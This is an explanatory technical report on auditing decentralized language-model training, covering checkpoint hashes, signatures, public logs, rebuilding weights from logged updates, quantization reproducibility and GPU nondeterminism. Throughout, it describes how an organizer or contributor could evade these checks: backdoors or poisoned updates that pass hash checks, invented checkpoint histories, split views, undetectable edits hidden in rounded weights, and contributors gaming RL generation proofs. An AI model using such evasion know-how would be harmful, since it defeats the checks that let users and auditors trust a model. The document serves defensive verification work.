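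Covenant AI's progress report illustrates the difference. To check whether its model was learning at a normal rate, Templar Research compared it mainly with LLM360's K2, which is of similar size and has public checkpoints. The comparison at 420 billion tokens used K2's checkpoint 108. K2's last checkpoint, at 1.4 trillion tokens, is number 360, so its developers saved one about every 3.9 billion tokens, equivalent to about 20 Covenant-72B rounds. At 420 billion tokens, Covenant AI was on its second release.

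The most open run at present is Marin's, which is centralized. The project, which started at Stanford, began training a model with 535 billion weights on about 18 trillion tokens in August 2026. Its developers publish the code, data recipe, training curves and failed experiments while the run is under way, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). They also publicly predicted the model's score on a standard benchmark after pretraining. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) said pretraining would end on December 1.

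Publishing during a run has some value as evidence, because a dishonest organizer can't wait for the final weights and then invent a history that fits them. If other people keep copies, each day's log limits what the organizer can claim later, although the logs still come from the organizer, whose honesty is in question. The prediction adds a little more evidence, since a score far from the forecast would need explaining. Neither the logs nor the prediction would expose a few hundred poisoned documents, because the earlier backdoor experiments showed that these barely change a model's general performance.

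Central runs are easier to document because one trainer has the whole training state and can save it in one place, whereas Covenant-72B's training state was spread across its contributors. Souly and colleagues resumed Pythia from a shared checkpoint. They could have continued training Covenant-72B from one too, but not in the way the original contributors would have.

Outsiders have tested the released weights of some decentralized runs. Lidin and colleagues, for instance, ran seven benchmarks on INTELLECT-1 and Consilience under the same conditions as their own model. Such a check can confirm that the weights perform as the organizer reported. To test the training history, someone would have to repeat at least one contributor's steps in one round, starting from that contributor's own training state, and compare the result with the stored update.

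Decentralized runs have one advantage over central runs, where the developer may be the only party that ever held the weights during training. In Covenant-72B, every active contributor ended each round with its own copy of the model, so any contributor who still had the last round's weights could have noticed if the organizer had published a different base model. An outsider could check this by asking several former contributors for the hash of their final copy, although one person may have controlled several of the identities. None of the contributors can vouch for the chat version, which Covenant AI trained offline.

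## What do checkpoint hashes and signatures prove?

To check Covenant-72B's final weights, an outsider has to find former contributors and ask them for hashes. An organizer could avoid this by publishing a hash of the shared weights after every round. Covenant-72B trained on 1.1 trillion tokens over about 5,500 rounds. At 32 bytes each, the hashes would take up 176 kilobytes, compared with about 800 terabytes for the checkpoints themselves. A well-made series of hashes establishes which files existed and by when, but not that any training took place.

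### Publishing a series of checkpoints

Most of the steps below come from software signing. Several also appear in AOSSIE's *OpenVerifiableLLM*, an open-source project to build a training pipeline that outsiders can audit.

1. Save the weights in a format with fixed bytes. The same numbers can produce different files. According to AOSSIE, the .pt format of PyTorch, a common training library, includes timestamps and other metadata that change with every save, so the project uses the safetensors format instead. One of its own experiments was kinder to .pt. ryoari (2026), in *Checkpoint reproducibility and entropy sources in PyTorch training*, expected two saves of the same tiny model to have different hashes, but they matched on the version of PyTorch tested. An organizer who hashes the numbers themselves doesn't have to worry about which version behaves well.

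2. Hash each tensor. A tensor is a table of numbers, such as the weights of one layer. The hash should cover its name, shape and number format as well as its values, because a 2-by-3 table and a 3-by-2 table can consist of the same bytes. Separate hashes also show which parts of a model changed. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, offer a hash for every layer, which helps when someone claims to have fine-tuned only some layers and left the rest alone.

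3. Combine the hashes into a Merkle root. The tree should include the other files a user needs, such as the settings and the chat template, which is the fixed text placed around a user's message. Some known backdoors sit entirely in the chat template and leave the weights untouched. If anyone is to replay the training, the tree also has to cover the rest of the training state. In a decentralized run, each contributor would have to hash its own part.

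4. Include the previous record. The organizer writes a short manifest *m* with the root, the round number, the code version and a hash of the data. The record for checkpoint *k* is then *r*ₖ = hash(*m*ₖ, *r*ₖ₋₁). Changing one weight in checkpoint 3 changes *r*₃ and every record after it, so the last record fixes the whole series.

5. Sign the record. Sigstore, a public service for signing software, removes the need to guard a secret key for years. The signer logs in through an existing account, for instance with Google or Microsoft, and receives a certificate that links a new key to that account for about ten minutes. After signing, the signer never needs the key again.

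6. Post the signed record to a public log, which returns a Merkle proof that the record is in it. The date has to come from the log's operator, a blockchain or some other outside party, since an organizer can write any date into its own manifest.

Hashing, signing and logging a model's weights takes little computing. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) reports timings from a server with 128 virtual processors. Hashing an 8-billion-weight Llama model took about one second. Hashing the 405-billion-weight version, whose files total 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, largely because the files didn't fit in the server's memory. Signing and logging added less than a second in both cases. Gan and Ghodsi hash models on the GPU, where the weights already are during training, and report speeds up to 269 times those of a CPU.

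If a downloaded file matches such a record, the verifier knows that it is the file the organizer signed, that it existed by the logged date and that nobody has altered it since. AOSSIE found that when someone edits the weights after training, a replay of the loss curve still looks normal, because the training itself was normal. A hash comparison can detect such an edit, but only if someone recorded the hash before the edit was made. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing as early as possible because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication.

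### An invented history

Suppose a model has a single weight, and honest training produces the checkpoints 0.10, 0.37, 0.52 and 0.58. A dishonest organizer who already has the value 0.58 from somewhere else can invent the series 0.10, 0.26, 0.42 and 0.58 by taking equal steps from start to end. The organizer can hash, chain, sign and log either series, and every hash in the invented one will match its file.

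If the model has billions of weights, a verifier might catch such a crude forgery by running the middle checkpoints, which would probably predict text much worse than real ones. Checking the hashes would not expose it, because each hash would match its checkpoint.

A small program written for OpenVerifiableLLM also shows, unintentionally, that a verifier who only compares hashes can't distinguish real fine-tuning from an arbitrary change to the weights. ryoari's *feat* (2026), a proposed addition to the project, trains a tiny model, "fine-tunes" it, and records the hashes of both versions in a manifest. The fine-tuning step adds 0.001 to every weight, without using any data or calculating a loss. The final check recalculates the two hashes and reports that they match the manifest. The manifest has a hand-typed label where the dataset's hash should be, but this doesn't affect the result. ryoari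 presented the program as a minimal demonstration and left replay for later.

Adding a written account of the training to the signed record doesn't solve this. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes claims that a model has a certain hash from claims that a certain process made it from certain inputs, but both end with the words "as attested by identity A". Users decide whether to trust A, and they trust A less if a claim turns out to be false. This is sensible between a company and its regular suppliers, but in a decentralized release, A is the organizer, whose claims users are trying to verify.

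The signature is still useful because the organizer can't plausibly deny having published two checkpoints if someone later replays the training and shows that the first doesn't lead to the second.

### Posting during the run

Logging checkpoints during the run, like Marin's public logs, limits how much of the training history an organizer can make up later. Suppose a run lasts 90 days and the organizer logs a checkpoint every ten. By day 50, five checkpoints are fixed. An organizer who then decides to switch to a different model has to make it appear to follow from the fifth checkpoint, and a verifier who replays the next ten days of training should find that the steps don't lead to that model.

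An organizer who had the other model ready on day 1 is harder to catch because they could prepare all nine checkpoints in advance and release them on schedule. AOSSIE's remedy is to log the Merkle root of the ordered training data before training starts, so that a forger can't later pick data to suit the checkpoints. A stricter rule would set the data order for each ten-day stretch using a public random number revealed only when the stretch begins. Checkpoints prepared earlier could not have come from training on the data in that order. In both cases, someone has to replay some of the training to find the mismatch.

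As a simpler check, contributors can hash their copy of the shared weights after each round and compare the result with the organizer's record. If several independent contributors sign the same record, the organizer can't later swap in another base model without their help.

### Different histories for different people

Suppose an organizer signs two versions of the final weights, gives a clean one to reviewers, and sends one with a backdoor to a particular company. Both signatures are valid, and neither recipient can tell from its own copy that the other version exists.

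A public log makes it hard for an organizer to hide two versions of the same checkpoint, provided that users reject any file whose record isn't in the log. The organizer then has to log both versions, and anyone watching the log will see them. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the benefit as knowing that you see the same version as everyone else. They expect publishers to watch the log for signatures they didn't make. When the publisher is the suspect, contributors and outsiders have to watch it instead.

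The organizer could avoid detection if the log's operator removed an entry, so the log has to be append-only, meaning entries can be added but never changed or deleted. A Merkle tree lets outsiders check this. If four new files, E to H, are added to the earlier tree of files A to D, the new root is the hash of the old root joined to the root of the new files. The operator supplies the root for E to H, and anyone who wrote down the old root can hash the two together and compare the result with the new root. The result would not match if the operator had removed or altered B. This doesn't stop an operator from keeping two separate logs, so independent parties still need to compare the roots they receive.

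### Conversion, merging and rounding

Many people run a converted copy of the file that came out of training, and a legitimate conversion changes the hash just as tampering does.

Merging a model's files into one, or converting them to another format by only copying the numbers, changes the file hashes but not the tensors, so tensor hashes still match. Some converters rename or rearrange tensors, and the verifier then needs the same converter and version to repeat the step. Quantization is harder to verify because it changes nearly all the numbers. It rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which lets the model fit on a smaller computer.

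Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for rounded models. Two had no weight file, and none of the other 198 recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the rounded file exactly. The original weights and any calibration data were in principle available for 148 of them, but none of the 198 recorded how the rounding program was compiled, and only 19 named its release.

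They then tried to rebuild eight rounded files from four repositories with unusually good descriptions. Following the descriptions reproduced one file exactly. Adding two details raised this to seven on an x86 processor and five on an ARM processor. The first was the recipe, which lists how many bits each tensor gets. The second was a compiler setting that decides whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The difference can change the scale chosen for a block of weights, and therefore the stored bytes. The eighth file, made with an older release, matched none of the six configurations they tried.

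Calibration data caused a separate problem. The rounding program uses these statistics, collected by running the model on sample text, to identify which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai recalculated them for one model from the same text, and none of the 186 sets of values matched the published ones exactly. Rounding the model again with the recalculated statistics changed 141 of its 335 tensors.

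Accepting a rebuilt file that is close but not identical leaves room for tampering. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, a dishonest converter could make about two million small random edits that a verifier couldn't distinguish from ordinary differences between machines. Deliberately chosen edits can have a greater effect with fewer changes. Liu and Tsai made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly changing the numbers for a single token, and none of their statistical tests detected the change.

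New files can be made to match exactly. Turning off the combined multiply-and-add made the outputs identical on both platforms in the main comparison, and the model's perplexity rose by 0.06%, which is within measurement error. As of September 2026, llama.cpp, the program that does the rounding, did not turn it off by default.

To preserve the link, whoever converts a model should publish a signed manifest with the hashes of the input and output, the program's release and build settings, the type of processor, and the recipe. They must publish the calibration statistics as a file, with a hash, since others may be unable to recalculate them. Liu and Tsai also reproduced, bit for bit, one earlier conversion from a developer's own checkpoint to a 16-bit file, so a chain of such manifests could in principle reach back to the last checkpoint of a run. Such a chain would not reveal a model that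 someone had prepared to misbehave only after rounding, because the rounding follows the published recipe and an exact rebuild reproduces the misbehavior.

### Model signing since 2025

Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their uploads, but studies cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of its models used the feature. Without signatures, users depend on the security of the publisher's account, and in 2023 researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for the site. In May 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed that publishers sign models through Sigstore and record the signatures in its public log, and they released software for doing so.

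The first full version of the model-signing software came out in April 2025. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a standard format. An OMS signature covers a list of all the files in a release with their hashes. It can be made with Sigstore, a company's own certificate or a bare key, so a valid signature doesn't imply an entry in a public log.

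Signing practices differ in what they let a verifier check and in how established they are. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025. It signs them just before publication. Users can check the signature against NVIDIA's certificate to detect later tampering, but they can't use it to determine whether other users received the same file. Kaggle, Google's model hub, tried a version in which the hub signs each upload with the uploader's identity and logs it publicly. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but describes the work there as a prototype and an experiment. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore, but its *Signature verification* page still calls the feature experimental.

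Checkpoint hashes and signatures guard mainly against someone other than the publisher. When Google (2025) launched the signing software, it wrote that users could trust a signed model "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". If an organizer plants a backdoor before signing, the model still passes all these checks. The Coalition for Secure AI's guide describes a higher level, with signed statements about how a model was made, but in September 2025 the signing software's support for them was still planned for future releases.

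### OpenVerifiableLLM

AOSSIE's project goes further than signing by using the hashes to check replayed training. Its trainer saves the full training state at regular points, beginning with the seeded starting weights so that a verifier can also check the first stretch of training. A second program loads a saved state, repeats the training on the next portion of data, and compares the hash of the result with the next recorded hash. An auditor can check a few random stretches this way without retraining the whole model. *OpenVerifiableLLM* states that a determined forger could still build a series of saved states that passes such spot checks.

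The project is at an early stage and had not published a release by June 2026. Its developers promise exactly reproducible results only for training on a single GPU with the same hardware and software. They consider training on several GPUs experimental, because the order in which machines add up their results can change the last bits of the total. A decentralized run adds up results from many machines, often of different types.

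## Can the final weights be rebuilt from the logged updates?

In a decentralized run, the shared weights should change only through the contributors' updates, so a verifier can check the released weights without training data or retraining. The verifier takes the published starting weights, applies every accepted update in order by the stated rule, and compares the result with the released file. This requires only arithmetic on stored files, so it takes less compute than replaying even a short stretch of training, which means running the model on data again.

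Some systems already rebuild weights from updates for other reasons. In *Checkmate*, Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues describe a way to back up a model in a data center without pausing its training. The network copies the gradients (the adjustments that training machines exchange at each step) to a separate group of machines, which apply them to their own copy of the model. Machines that join a decentralized run late do much the same. Lidin and colleagues explain in their Gauntlet paper that checkpoints can be infrequent because a newcomer can load an old one and apply the stored updates it missed. A full rebuild would apply the updates from the whole run instead of only the last few rounds.

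### One round by hand

In the Covenant-72B report, Lidin and colleagues give the combining rule as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α × (1/R) × (Δ̂₁ + … + Δ̂ᵣ)

Here θₜ is the shared weights at the start of round *t*, R is the number of selected contributors, each Δ̂ is one contributor's compressed update, and α is the outer step size. An update is the starting weights minus the weights after local training, so subtracting it moves the shared weights toward the contributor's result.

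Take a model with three weights and two contributors, A and B. To compress an update, each contributor sends only its largest number. (The real system also rounds that number to two bits.)

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights at the start | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| A's weights after local training | 0.44 | −0.19 | 0.80 |
| A's full difference | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0 |
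| A sends | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| B's weights after local training | 0.48 | −0.20 | 0.89 |
| B's full difference | 0.02 | 0 | −0.09 |
| B sends | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Average of what they sent | 0.03 | 0 | −0.045 |
| New shared weights, with α = 1 | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.845 |

The verifier needs the first row, the two rows of sent numbers and α. If the third weight in the organizer's next checkpoint is 0.85, something other than these two updates changed it. Using the wrong α also causes a mismatch. With α = 0.65, the new weights would be 0.4805, −0.20 and 0.82925.

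### How large the log would be

Each Covenant-72B update was about 2 GB, estimated from the published settings. Contributors divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent 64 values from each block. Each value took 14 bits, 12 for its position in the block and 2 for the value itself. With 72.7 billion weights, each update contained 1.14 billion values. The estimated size agrees with the 146-fold compression that Lidin and colleagues report.

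Each update covers 30 local steps of 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 11.8 million tokens, so the main phase's 1.09 trillion tokens would need about 92,400 updates. The report's counts give a higher total of about 104,600, since pretraining ended at round 6,190 with an average of 16.9 selected contributors per round.

| Method of counting | Updates | Estimated log size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 trillion tokens ÷ 11.8 million | 92,400 | 184 TB |
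| 6,190 rounds × 16.9 selected updates | 104,600 | 208 TB |
| 6,190 rounds × 24.4 submitted updates | 151,000 | 300 TB |

With full batches, 104,600 updates would cover 1.23 trillion tokens, not 1.1 trillion. The difference may come from the correction that Templar Research applies for failed uploads, or from contributors that processed less than a full batch. Either way, the log of accepted updates is around 200 TB, about a quarter of the space needed to store a 16-bit checkpoint after every round.

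Compression is what makes the log affordable. Uncompressed, it would be about 30,000 TB.

Training took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six per weight per token, while a rebuild would take only about 10¹⁵. Downloading would take most of the time. At 500 megabits per second, the speed Lidin and colleagues assume for a contributor, 208 TB takes 39 days. Several verifiers could divide the work, each taking the rounds between two published checkpoints.

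A contributor could keep the log instead of the organizer. Every active contributor had to download all the selected updates, about 34 GB per round, so one who stayed for the whole run and saved those downloads would have the complete log.

### What else the log must contain

The updates and the formula are not enough. For Covenant-72B, a verifier would also need:

- The selection. The log must list which updates counted in each round. Late uploads remain in storage although the validator ignored them.
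- The rescaling. Before averaging, the software rescales updates relative to their median size, so that one enormous update can't dominate. The formula above leaves this step out, and someone who followed it literally would get the wrong weights.
- The step size. The cut in α from 1 to 0.65 came around local step 110,000, which is about round 3,670, but the verifier needs the exact round. If nobody recorded it, the verifier could try each candidate round. A dishonest organizer would gain little from this freedom, since choosing one number can't make billions of weights match.
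- Restarts. When a run goes back to an earlier checkpoint, the updates made after that checkpoint stay in storage but no longer count. In a code change from November 3, 2025, joellidin set the software to start from a checkpoint saved at "window" 59,057. The run had only 6,190 rounds, so this number comes from a different counter, and the log has to connect the two.

Even in an honest run, the weights can jump in ways the logged updates don't explain. Templar Research reports that the validator sometimes became unstable, for instance when it ran out of memory, and that contributors then fell out of sync and had to reload a checkpoint. If the validator came back from a crash with slightly wrong weights and everyone copied them, the shared weights would jump this way. The organizer would need to log the event and keep the checkpoint from that moment.

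Some of these records were at risk during the run. *v2.1.19* (joellidin, 2026) describes a January 2026 software update that extended a clean-up script to files labeled "aggregator" and "peers", which, judging by their names, hold combined updates and lists of contributors.

The records a verifier needs depend on how the run combines updates. DiLoCo, the method behind INTELLECT-1, adds momentum, which carries part of each round's change into later rounds. A verifier can recalculate the momentum from the updates, but must start from round one or from a checkpoint that includes it. In the 1.2-billion-weight Gauntlet run, the software reduced the combined update to a plus or minus sign for each weight, so every weight moved up or down by the same amount. Storing only those signs takes about 150 MB per round, or 3 TB for all 20,000 rounds. Such a log would be enough to rebuild the weights, but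 not to identify who contributed to them.

### Adding in a different order

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

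The order of addition matters only for weights that received values from three or more contributors, because two numbers have the same sum in either order. If 17 contributors each picked one weight in 64 at random, about 0.2% of the weights, or 160 million, would be affected per round. Real contributors' choices probably overlap more because they train the same model.

Rounding errors should stay small in a rebuild because the logged updates are fixed. During training, a tiny difference in the weights changes the next update, which changes the weights further. In a rebuild, the errors add up but don't affect later updates. If the organizer kept the shared weights as 32-bit numbers and released them as 16-bit ones, nearly all of the rebuilt weights should match the release exactly.

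A standard of "nearly all" still allows small deliberate edits, as it does with rounded models. The organizer can avoid the problem by specifying the order of addition (for example, by contributor number), the number format and when to round. Everyone who follows these rules on suitable software then gets the same bits and can compare hashes.

Covenant-72B's software made a looser comparison, checking a few weights from each tensor against saved values and warning if they differed by more than 0.1. joellidin fixed a fault that had produced warnings of a 0.503 difference because the weights and saved values came from different positions in the tensor. A verifier who finds a mismatch should rule out this kind of error before suspecting tampering.

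Weights trained on Psyche are harder to rebuild exactly. The machines' copies of the model already differ slightly, and a rebuild would produce another close but not identical copy. Machines also start the next step while updates are still arriving, so they apply the update from step 0 at step 2, and the log would have to record this delay. Since contributors upload a checkpoint after each block of steps, a verifier could rebuild one block at a time to keep differences from accumulating over the run. The verifier would still have to decide how much difference to allow. Nous Research faces the same choice when it compares contributors' results, and warns that a lax limit would let attackers exert a subtle, steady influence.

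Psyche's contributors announce each update with its hash. Any machine in the run could have saved both, and an outsider could later check the saved updates against hashes saved by someone else.

### What a match would rule out

The check proves nothing unless the starting weights are fixed independently. Otherwise, someone could take any log and any final model, undo the logged updates, and publish the result as the "starting weights", and the rebuild would match perfectly. Shavit's remedy of generating the starting weights from a known seed prevents this, because the seed would not produce the weights obtained by working backward.

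If the starting weights are fixed and the update rule is exact, a match between the rebuilt and released weights rules out any unlogged change to the shared weights, including an edit between rounds, an update that counted for more than its share, and a different base model swapped in at the end. Editing one weight in one round is enough to cause a mismatch. If the organizer also published a hash of the weights after every round, the verifier can find the first round that doesn't match.

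A harmful update passes this check if the organizer logged it like any other. A contributor, or an organizer using an invented identity, may have trained on poisoned text, and the rebuild will include the resulting update because the rule requires it. Compression limits each update to changing at most one weight in 64, and averaging with the other updates dilutes its effect. Someone trying to turn the shared weights into a privately trained model would therefore need many updates over many rounds, all of which would be in the log. But the log would not show that they were false, and a verifier would have to replay the supposed local training to find out.

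The check also doesn't verify the selection, and the scoring rule behind it changed during the run. For instance, joellidin's November change gave contributors a final score of zero if their running score on one test fell below 0.10. This rule applied after a warm-up of ten windows.

Rebuilding the weights from logged updates can't verify claims about the training data, because the updates contain no text. It also can't verify the chat version, because that model's offline training left no contributors' updates to add up. A rebuild would cover the last 90 decentralized rounds, when higher-quality data was added near the end of pretraining.

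### What is missing for replaying a contributor

A rebuild gives the verifier the shared weights at the start of every round. These are much of what they need to replay a contributor's local training, but the rebuild does not recover the contributor's private state.

That state includes a store of the changes that compression cut from earlier updates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calls this technique error feedback accumulation. In Covenant-72B, a contributor multiplied its store by 0.95 and added it to the next round's difference before choosing what to send.

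In the example above, contributor A had −0.01 left over for weight 2. Suppose A's next round of training gives a difference of 0.012 for weight 1 and −0.005 for weight 2. A verifier who doesn't know about the leftover would expect A to send 0.012 for weight 1. But A adds 0.95 × −0.01 to the difference for weight 2, gets −0.0145, and sends that instead, so the honest update and the verifier's replay contain different weights.

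The optimizer's state is also missing. At 4 bytes per number, Adam's two running averages take up 582 GB for a model this size, and the unsent changes take up another 291 GB. Saving both for every accepted update would require about 91,000 TB. It would be more practical for contributors to publish a hash of their private state each round and keep the full state for a few rounds.

A verifier could also approximate the lost state. After 90 rounds, only about 1% of an old leftover remains, and Adam's averages fade within about three rounds. Starting 90 rounds early with both empty would give nearly the right state. This would take about 30 hours on eight B200 chips, and it only works if the contributor took part in all 90 rounds and kept a record of its data order and code. Even then, small errors in the state can change which values are sent when two candidates are close in size.

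The remaining gaps concern settings. Contributors could change their local script, and the validator tolerated slightly outdated copies of the model, so a contributor may not have started from exactly the shared weights. The local learning rate does not affect a rebuild, but a replay requires it, and the published accounts differ. Under joellidin's November change, the rate would stay flat for 1,000 rounds, but the 13,500 steps that Lidin and colleagues report are 450 rounds. Under the January update, the rate would decline over 550 rounds in the final phase, but the run ended 90 rounds after that phase began. Someone presumably revised both plans, and a replay requires the settings actually used.

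### Reinforcement-learning runs

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers takes most of the computing, so decentralized projects often have contributors do it and train the model on central machines. The contributors then send text instead of updates, so a verifier has no contributor updates to add up. The verifier would first check whether the text came from the right checkpoint.

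INTELLECT-2 used a proof for this that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, describe.

1. While writing an answer, the contributor's machine looks at the model's last internal layer once every 32 tokens and records the 128 largest numbers there. Large numbers are the least affected by rounding differences between machines.
2. It packs them into a proof of 258 bytes. The layer's full output for 32 tokens would take 262 KB in an 8-billion-weight Llama model.
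3. The checker runs the finished text through the stated model in a single pass, which is much faster than writing it token by token, and finds the largest numbers again.
4. It accepts the proof if at most 38 of the 128 numbers differ in rough size and the others differ only slightly in their finer digits.

When the same model ran on different chips and software, at most 28 numbers differed in rough size. At least 67 differed when someone had secretly added instructions to the prompt, and at least 125 when the model was different, so the method made no errors in these tests. But Ong and colleagues say that slight changes to a model's weights are much harder to detect, and reinforcement learning makes slight changes. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of weights kept the same 16-bit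 value from one training step to the next. A proof may therefore fail to distinguish this checkpoint from the previous one, even if it easily distinguishes two different models.

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a similar system with smaller proofs of 4 bytes per checked token. A random guess has a 0.16% chance of passing at one token, and the validator checks 16 tokens, which Templar Research equates to 148 bits of security. The real figure is lower because sums like those in the proof cluster around zero, but guessing still has almost no chance of success. However, a contributor who has a slightly older checkpoint can use it to compute a proof instead of guessing.

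Contributors found other ways to cheat once the system was running. Some wrote answers with a smaller model and then ran the text through the correct one to produce the proof. Others changed the first few words of an answer to give away the solution. Both methods passed because the proof shows only that the correct model processed the text, not that it generated it. Templar Research responded by checking how probable each word of an answer is under the correct model, especially the least probable tenth. This test sometimes flags honest work, so the validator acts only when a large share of a contributor's answers fail.

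The validator checks only a sample of the answers, while the trainer is already using them. A false answer can therefore influence one "window" of about six minutes before the contributor faces a penalty. An outsider would have time to check every stored answer after the run. According to Grail's *Miner Setup*, the randomness for each window comes from public sources, which should help outsiders confirm that contributors received the correct problems.

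Outsiders would also need every checkpoint the contributors used. In Miahi and Belilovsky's method, the trainer publishes only the weights whose 16-bit values changed. For a model with 7 billion weights, this took about 108 MB per checkpoint instead of 14 GB. Each file holds the new values rather than the differences, so rebuilding requires no addition or rounding. In a live run, every rebuilt checkpoint matched the trainer's checksum.

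These files don't show why the weights changed, and the trainer could write any values into them. Templar Research describes grail's whole training loop as public and verifiable, but its central trainer receives three to four times as many answers as it can use and picks among them. Even if every answer were genuine, the organizer could choose among them dishonestly, mix in private data or edit the weights.

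The published checkpoints are also not precise enough to recalculate the trainer's steps. The trainer keeps a private 32-bit copy of the weights, where small changes build up before they appear in the 16-bit checkpoints. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.1 can move in the same direction for 80 steps before its 16-bit value changes. For anyone to check a step, the organizer would have to publish the 32-bit weights and the optimizer state (about 84 GB in total for 7 billion weights), along with the answers used and their order. The verifier would then have to repeat the step, probably on different hardware from the trainer's.

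## Can a training step be repeated exactly on other hardware?

A contributor's update follows from its training state, data and code, so a verifier who has all three can repeat the steps and compare the results. With the same type of GPU and the same software, the verifier can get exactly the same bits. In recent tests, this added a few percent to training time. With a different type of GPU, two honest parties will normally get slightly different weights, and their hashes won't match. Researchers have produced identical results on different types of GPU, but only for small models or on one GPU at a time. Others accept small differences and check for ones too large to come from honest training. This works on more kinds of hardware, but a cheat can still make changes small enough to pass the check.

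### Why honest machines disagree

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, and near 100,000,000 the values it can represent are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas a machine that subtracts first and then adds the 1 gets 1.

A training step involves far more additions than a rebuild from logged updates, because matrix multiplication sums long rows of products. A GPU splits each sum among many threads and then combines the partial sums. GPUs with different numbers of cores or different memory split the work differently, so they add the numbers in a different order.

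The order can vary even on a single GPU, if groups of threads add their partial sums to a shared total as soon as they finish. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. Across ten runs of the same backward pass (the half of a training step that calculates the gradients), the largest difference in any gradient value averaged 0.00024 in one setting and 0.00049 in another. There was no difference when the order was fixed.

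The order of additions is the main cause of differing bits. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists others: the precision of the partial sums, whether the chip rounds between a multiplication and the addition that follows, and when it rounds the result to the output format. In NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, such choices depend on the size of the matrices, and NVIDIA doesn't fully disclose them. A driver update can change the bits even if the training program stays the same.

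The differences start tiny but can grow from one training step to the next. If a difference of one part in ten million grew by 1% at each step, it would reach 0.2% after 1,000 steps.

Real training runs diverge across hardware, though not at a fixed rate. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, the A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti, with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type of GPU matched exactly, but the weights from different types moved further apart as training went on. Models trained on different types can have similar accuracy and still give very different answers to individual inputs.

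A verifier can limit this growth by starting from a recent checkpoint instead of the beginning of the run, but a single step is enough to change a hash.

### Reproducible builds

Software developers face a similar problem. Users can read a program's source code, but the file they run is a compiled version, and whoever compiled it could have added something. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reports that projects such as Debian, Tails and NixOS have put substantial work into reproducible builds so that users don't have to trust the machine that compiled their software.

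Hatta wants to hold AI training to the same standard. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grades releases by how much they disclose. Hatta finds that even a release in its top class, with all 17 components published, doesn't guarantee that someone else will get identical weights, because the hardware and the scheduling of work also affect the result.

Ordinary software builds are usually hard to reproduce because of details such as timestamps and the order of files, which developers can fix without making the program slower. In training, GPUs get part of their speed from adding numbers in a flexible order. Repeating a training run also takes much more computation. A volunteer can recompile many programs on a home computer, but could not retrain Covenant-72B on one. Someone verifying a large run therefore has to repeat stretches of it, which requires saved training states that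 a software build doesn't need.

### Exact results on matching hardware

The simplest way to repeat a training step exactly is for each contributor to record its GPU type, driver version and software versions, and for the verifier to use the same ones. The software must also add numbers in a fixed order, which can slow it down because some threads must wait for others.

FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for calculating attention, has a mode that fixes the order of operations. Qiang and colleagues report that the backward pass can process up to 37.9% less data per second in this mode. They rearranged the work so that threads spend less time waiting, which made the fixed-order version up to 1.28 times as fast. The gain averaged about 5% for a whole block of a model, which includes parts they didn't change.

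The backward pass of attention is only part of a training step, so determinism slows the whole step by less than 37.9%. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* measured the overall slowdown because the cryptographic proofs it proposes need exact repetition. The test used a Llama model with 7 billion weights, trained on eight H100 GPUs. Fixing the order made each step 1.6% slower with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% slower with 4,096 and 8.2% slower with 8,192. Covenant-72B used sequences of 2,048 tokens, so 1.6% is the closest comparison, although that model is about ten times as large.

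The slowdown may be greater when several GPUs share the calculation of a single layer (tensor parallelism), because they have to add up their partial results at every layer. The two settings that made this addition exact cut communication speed between the GPUs by 64% and 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that the faster setting could make a training step take 6–10% longer, but that the effect may be small if the GPUs can calculate while they communicate. They have not measured it in a full training run.

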